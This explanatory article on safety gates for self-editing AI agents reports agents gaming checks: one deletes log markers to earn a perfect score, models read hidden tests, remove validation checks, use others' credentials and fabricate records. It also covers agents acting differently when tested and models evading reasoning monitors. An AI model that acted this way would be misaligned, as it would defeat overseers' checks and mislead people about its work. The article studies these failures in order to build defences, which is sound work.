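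Over 150 iterations, one agent scored 1.67 by honest means. Its ancestors had improved the logging and then tried several remedies, such as deleting an invented result from the output when no tool had run. Another agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the markers from the log, although its instructions told it not to change them. Without the markers, the checking program detected nothing, but the model went on inventing tool calls.

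The published change looks like routine tidying because it replaces marked text with a neater record format. It shows no sign of a plan to deceive, and none was necessary, because a single edit could remove the markers and receive a higher score. A gate that adopts the highest scorer would have installed this agent instead of the honest one.

The researchers noticed the problem by reading the changes, since the system keeps every change together with the version it came from. Sakana AI says this record let them catch the problem quickly. They could not have found it from the score, although a perfect result after two edits might have made a reviewer suspicious.

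As their main precaution, the researchers hid the detector from the agent while it modified itself, because they had found that tampering was more frequent when the agent could see the detector. The perfect score came from a run with this precaution in place, in which the agent could still edit the logging that the detector depended on. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest exploring a part of the system that the agent cannot modify and that could evaluate and halt the rest. Sakana AI says that more work is needed to stop the model from attempting such cheating at all.

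The shop can guard against this failure by recording tool calls outside the assistant and testing the detector on every candidate. For the test, an engineer can plant one invented tool call in each candidate's records and throw out the result if the detector misses it.

### When the treatment of cheating decides the score

Current models also get around checks that they cannot edit. METR (2026), which independently tests AI models, tried to measure the length of tasks, in human working time, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some cases, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers.

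| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing systems. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post, though METR says their review changed none of its conclusions.

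METR's finding concerns one model's ability, not a loop of self-edits, but a gate also has to decide how to score suspected cheating for every candidate. Discarding suspicious runs is a mistake, since METR lost all its data on several informative long tasks that way. The shop should count a detected cheat as a failure, but an undetected cheat still counts as a success, and a few of these are enough for an edit to pass. Suppose an edit leads the assistant to fake success on 20 of the 29 ordinary tasks that the incumbent fails, and the scorer catches three fakes in four. The other five count as wins, and five wins without a loss pass McNemar's test at the 5% threshold.

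METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats. Most self-edits change such wording, so an edit could raise the rate of cheating without mentioning tests.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports similar behaviour in the company's own models outside capability tests. Auditor agents, which adapt tasks and environments to provoke misbehaviour, found models that used other people's credentials to complete a task, removed validation checks that blocked progress, and fabricated replacement records without telling the user. Because the auditors searched for such cases, the findings don't measure how common the behaviour is in ordinary work. The removed validation checks matter most for a gate, because a self-editing agent can make such a removal permanent.

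### Agents that recognize a test

An agent can leave the tests untouched and still make them misleading if it behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Researchers call the ability to recognize a test "evaluation awareness". *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post by researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI, says that evaluation awareness has already influenced alignment test results. According to OpenAI, more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that seem deliberately placed. A test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may therefore seem artificial to the next.

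The effect does not always make models look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in comparable real use. The test measured whether agents respect warnings they encounter during long tasks. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In their reasoning, the models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

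The models' success rates varied widely with what they thought the test measured. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious planted instructions, presumably because they took the warning for an attack. Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment in which telling the agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong objective moved the results strongly in opposite directions. The tests only approximately match real cases, and six models from one company are a small sample.

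Another recent result points the other way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test environment that offers an obvious forbidden shortcut. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so this result may agree with Hsu and Arnesen's. Peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days.

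A gate made of obvious traps could overstate how much an update improves an agent. According to the same post, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on a benchmark of such traps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated about 30% of the time, so the gate would have recorded a threefold improvement. But Fable 5.2 did exploit flaws in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap, and the author's impression is that it exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

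Developers' own measurements suggest that models are increasingly aware of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), posted on the same forum, examines the company's safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state and found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. It gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic also acknowledges that its models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers can detect, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

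Builders of self-editing agents cannot avoid the problem by choosing other models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose from near zero to close to American levels within months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and several of the self-editing experiments above used models from the same families.

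None of these findings comes from a self-edit loop, and none shows an agent editing itself to behave well only in tests. OpenAI also found that models with better scores on its warning test tended to do better in real use, so the test still ranked them usefully. A gate that compares a candidate with a reference version therefore keeps some value, although two versions of one assistant differ much less than two models do.

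A fixed limit on the harm rate is affected more. Suppose the assistant recognizes 60% of the simulated impostors as tests and never causes harm in those conversations. Then 59 clean runs show only that its harm rate with real impostors is below about 12%, not 5%. The studies above disagree on the direction of the gap between tests and real use, so the shop can't correct for it with a fixed factor.

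Self-editing adds another risk, because an agent that keeps notes can write down what it believes a test measures. Knowledge of the objective changed behaviour in OpenAI's experiment. The shop should wipe the assistant's memory after every test run and keep test records out of its notes and skills. It can also search each edit for words such as "benchmark" or "simulated customer".

The shop could test whether recognizing a test changes an assistant's behaviour, as peralice did. It would run the same tasks with and without a line announcing a test, and investigate any candidate whose behaviour changes much more than the incumbent's. About 30 runs of each kind would usually reveal a shift as large as Fable 5.2's. This works only for fairly common misbehaviour, since an assistant that does no harm in either condition shows no difference. Nobody appears to have tried it as part of a gate.

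### Defences and their costs

| Defence | Evidence so far | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the proposer only pass or fail | Park and Choi: little loss of usefulness, with harm not measured | Rejected edits are harder to repair |
| Hide the cases and the scorer | *Darwin Gödel Machine*: less tampering, but not none | Does not stop an edit to the inputs of the check |
| Use fresh or rotating cases | Hu and Tang: no better final accuracy in one small test | New cases for every decision, often with the same blind spots |
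| Keep a reserve suite that never selects | Hu and Tang: removed the average bias from reported gains | Loses its independence once it influences decisions |
| Have a person review improbable gains | Ganesan: the threshold was probably too high for any edit to reach | Misses harmful edits with ordinary gains |
| Let an adversary audit the suite | Ganesan: found one fault and missed another. OpenAI: found several kinds of misbehaviour | Considerable computing, and it has to be repeated |

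Most of this evidence concerns accuracy or research scores, and none of it measures how much a defence reduces the share of harmful edits that a safety gate accepts over a long run.

Fresh cases are the defence with the firmest theory and can be the most expensive. Wei and colleagues derive a guarantee for a gate that draws m new tasks in each round. With K candidates per round, T rounds and a total error budget δ, the true change in the error rate exceeds the measured change by at most

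√(2 ln(KT/δ) / m),

with probability at least 1 − δ over the whole run. For one candidate per round, 200 rounds and a budget of 5%, keeping this margin to 10 points takes about 1,660 new tasks per round, and keeping it to 5 points takes about 6,600. Few operators could write that many tasks for the usefulness test.

Showing a harm rate below 5% takes far fewer conversations. With an error budget that shrinks as 1/k², even the 200th decision needs only 275 clean conversations, which a simulation can produce. But in the worked example, new conversations of the same kinds would leave the 13% unchanged, because the harmful edits lie outside what the suite covers.

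Test cases from real incidents can fill some of these gaps. In a post about models that work for long periods, OpenAI describes turning failures observed during internal use into adversarial tests. It found that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour once the model was in use. This is a company's account of its own models, but it is direct evidence that progress on a suite can carry over to real work when the cases come from that work.

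A reserve suite does not stop bad edits, but it can distinguish a proposer that has learned to avoid harm from one that has learned the gate's tests. Suppose the shop has a second set of tests that covers half of the harms missing from the gate, and the proposer never gets feedback from it. After the 200 candidates, the adopted assistant would fail about 2 of these tests in the first case and about 12 in the second. The gate's own log cannot show this difference. When the shop repairs the failures, it should move those cases into the gate and write new ones for the reserve.

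The same problem applies to monitors that read the agent's reasoning. METR finds it reassuring that OpenAI avoids training its models against their written reasoning, since such training would pressure them to conceal their intentions. METR adds that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer visible faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades this kind of monitoring better than the older GPT-6 Astra in some tests. If the gate rejected every candidate whose reasoning looked suspicious, the loop would favour agents whose reasoning looks innocent. A suspicious record should instead stop the loop and go to a person, and the proposer should not learn why.

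Review of improbable gains would have caught the Darwin Gödel Machine's perfect score, but it would catch few of the 24 harmful edits in the worked example, because each brings only an ordinary gain. The Infinity Machine adds a signal that takes less work to obtain. It requires a proposer to predict which tasks an edit will fix, compares the prediction with the results, and uses a proposer less often if its predictions keep failing. An edit that succeeds for a different reason from the one its proposer gave merits further review, even if the gain is small.

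An adversarial audit is the only one of these defences that looks for gaps in the gate. If the scorer accepts even one invalid solution, the Infinity Machine's autonomous mode sends the scorer back for repair, for at most three rounds. The three fully autonomous runs cost between $7.59 and $9.97 each in model usage, including the audit. OpenAI gives its auditors considerable computing power, lets them adapt after every attempt, and turns gaps they find into permanent tests.

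One audit before launch will not protect the shop for long. Raising coverage from 90% to 99% barely helped in the worked example, because the proposer kept moving to whatever remained uncovered. The auditor therefore has to run throughout the loop, starting each audit from the latest accepted edits, which show where the proposer is heading. If audits find new gaps faster than the shop can write tests for them, the shop should slow the proposer down.
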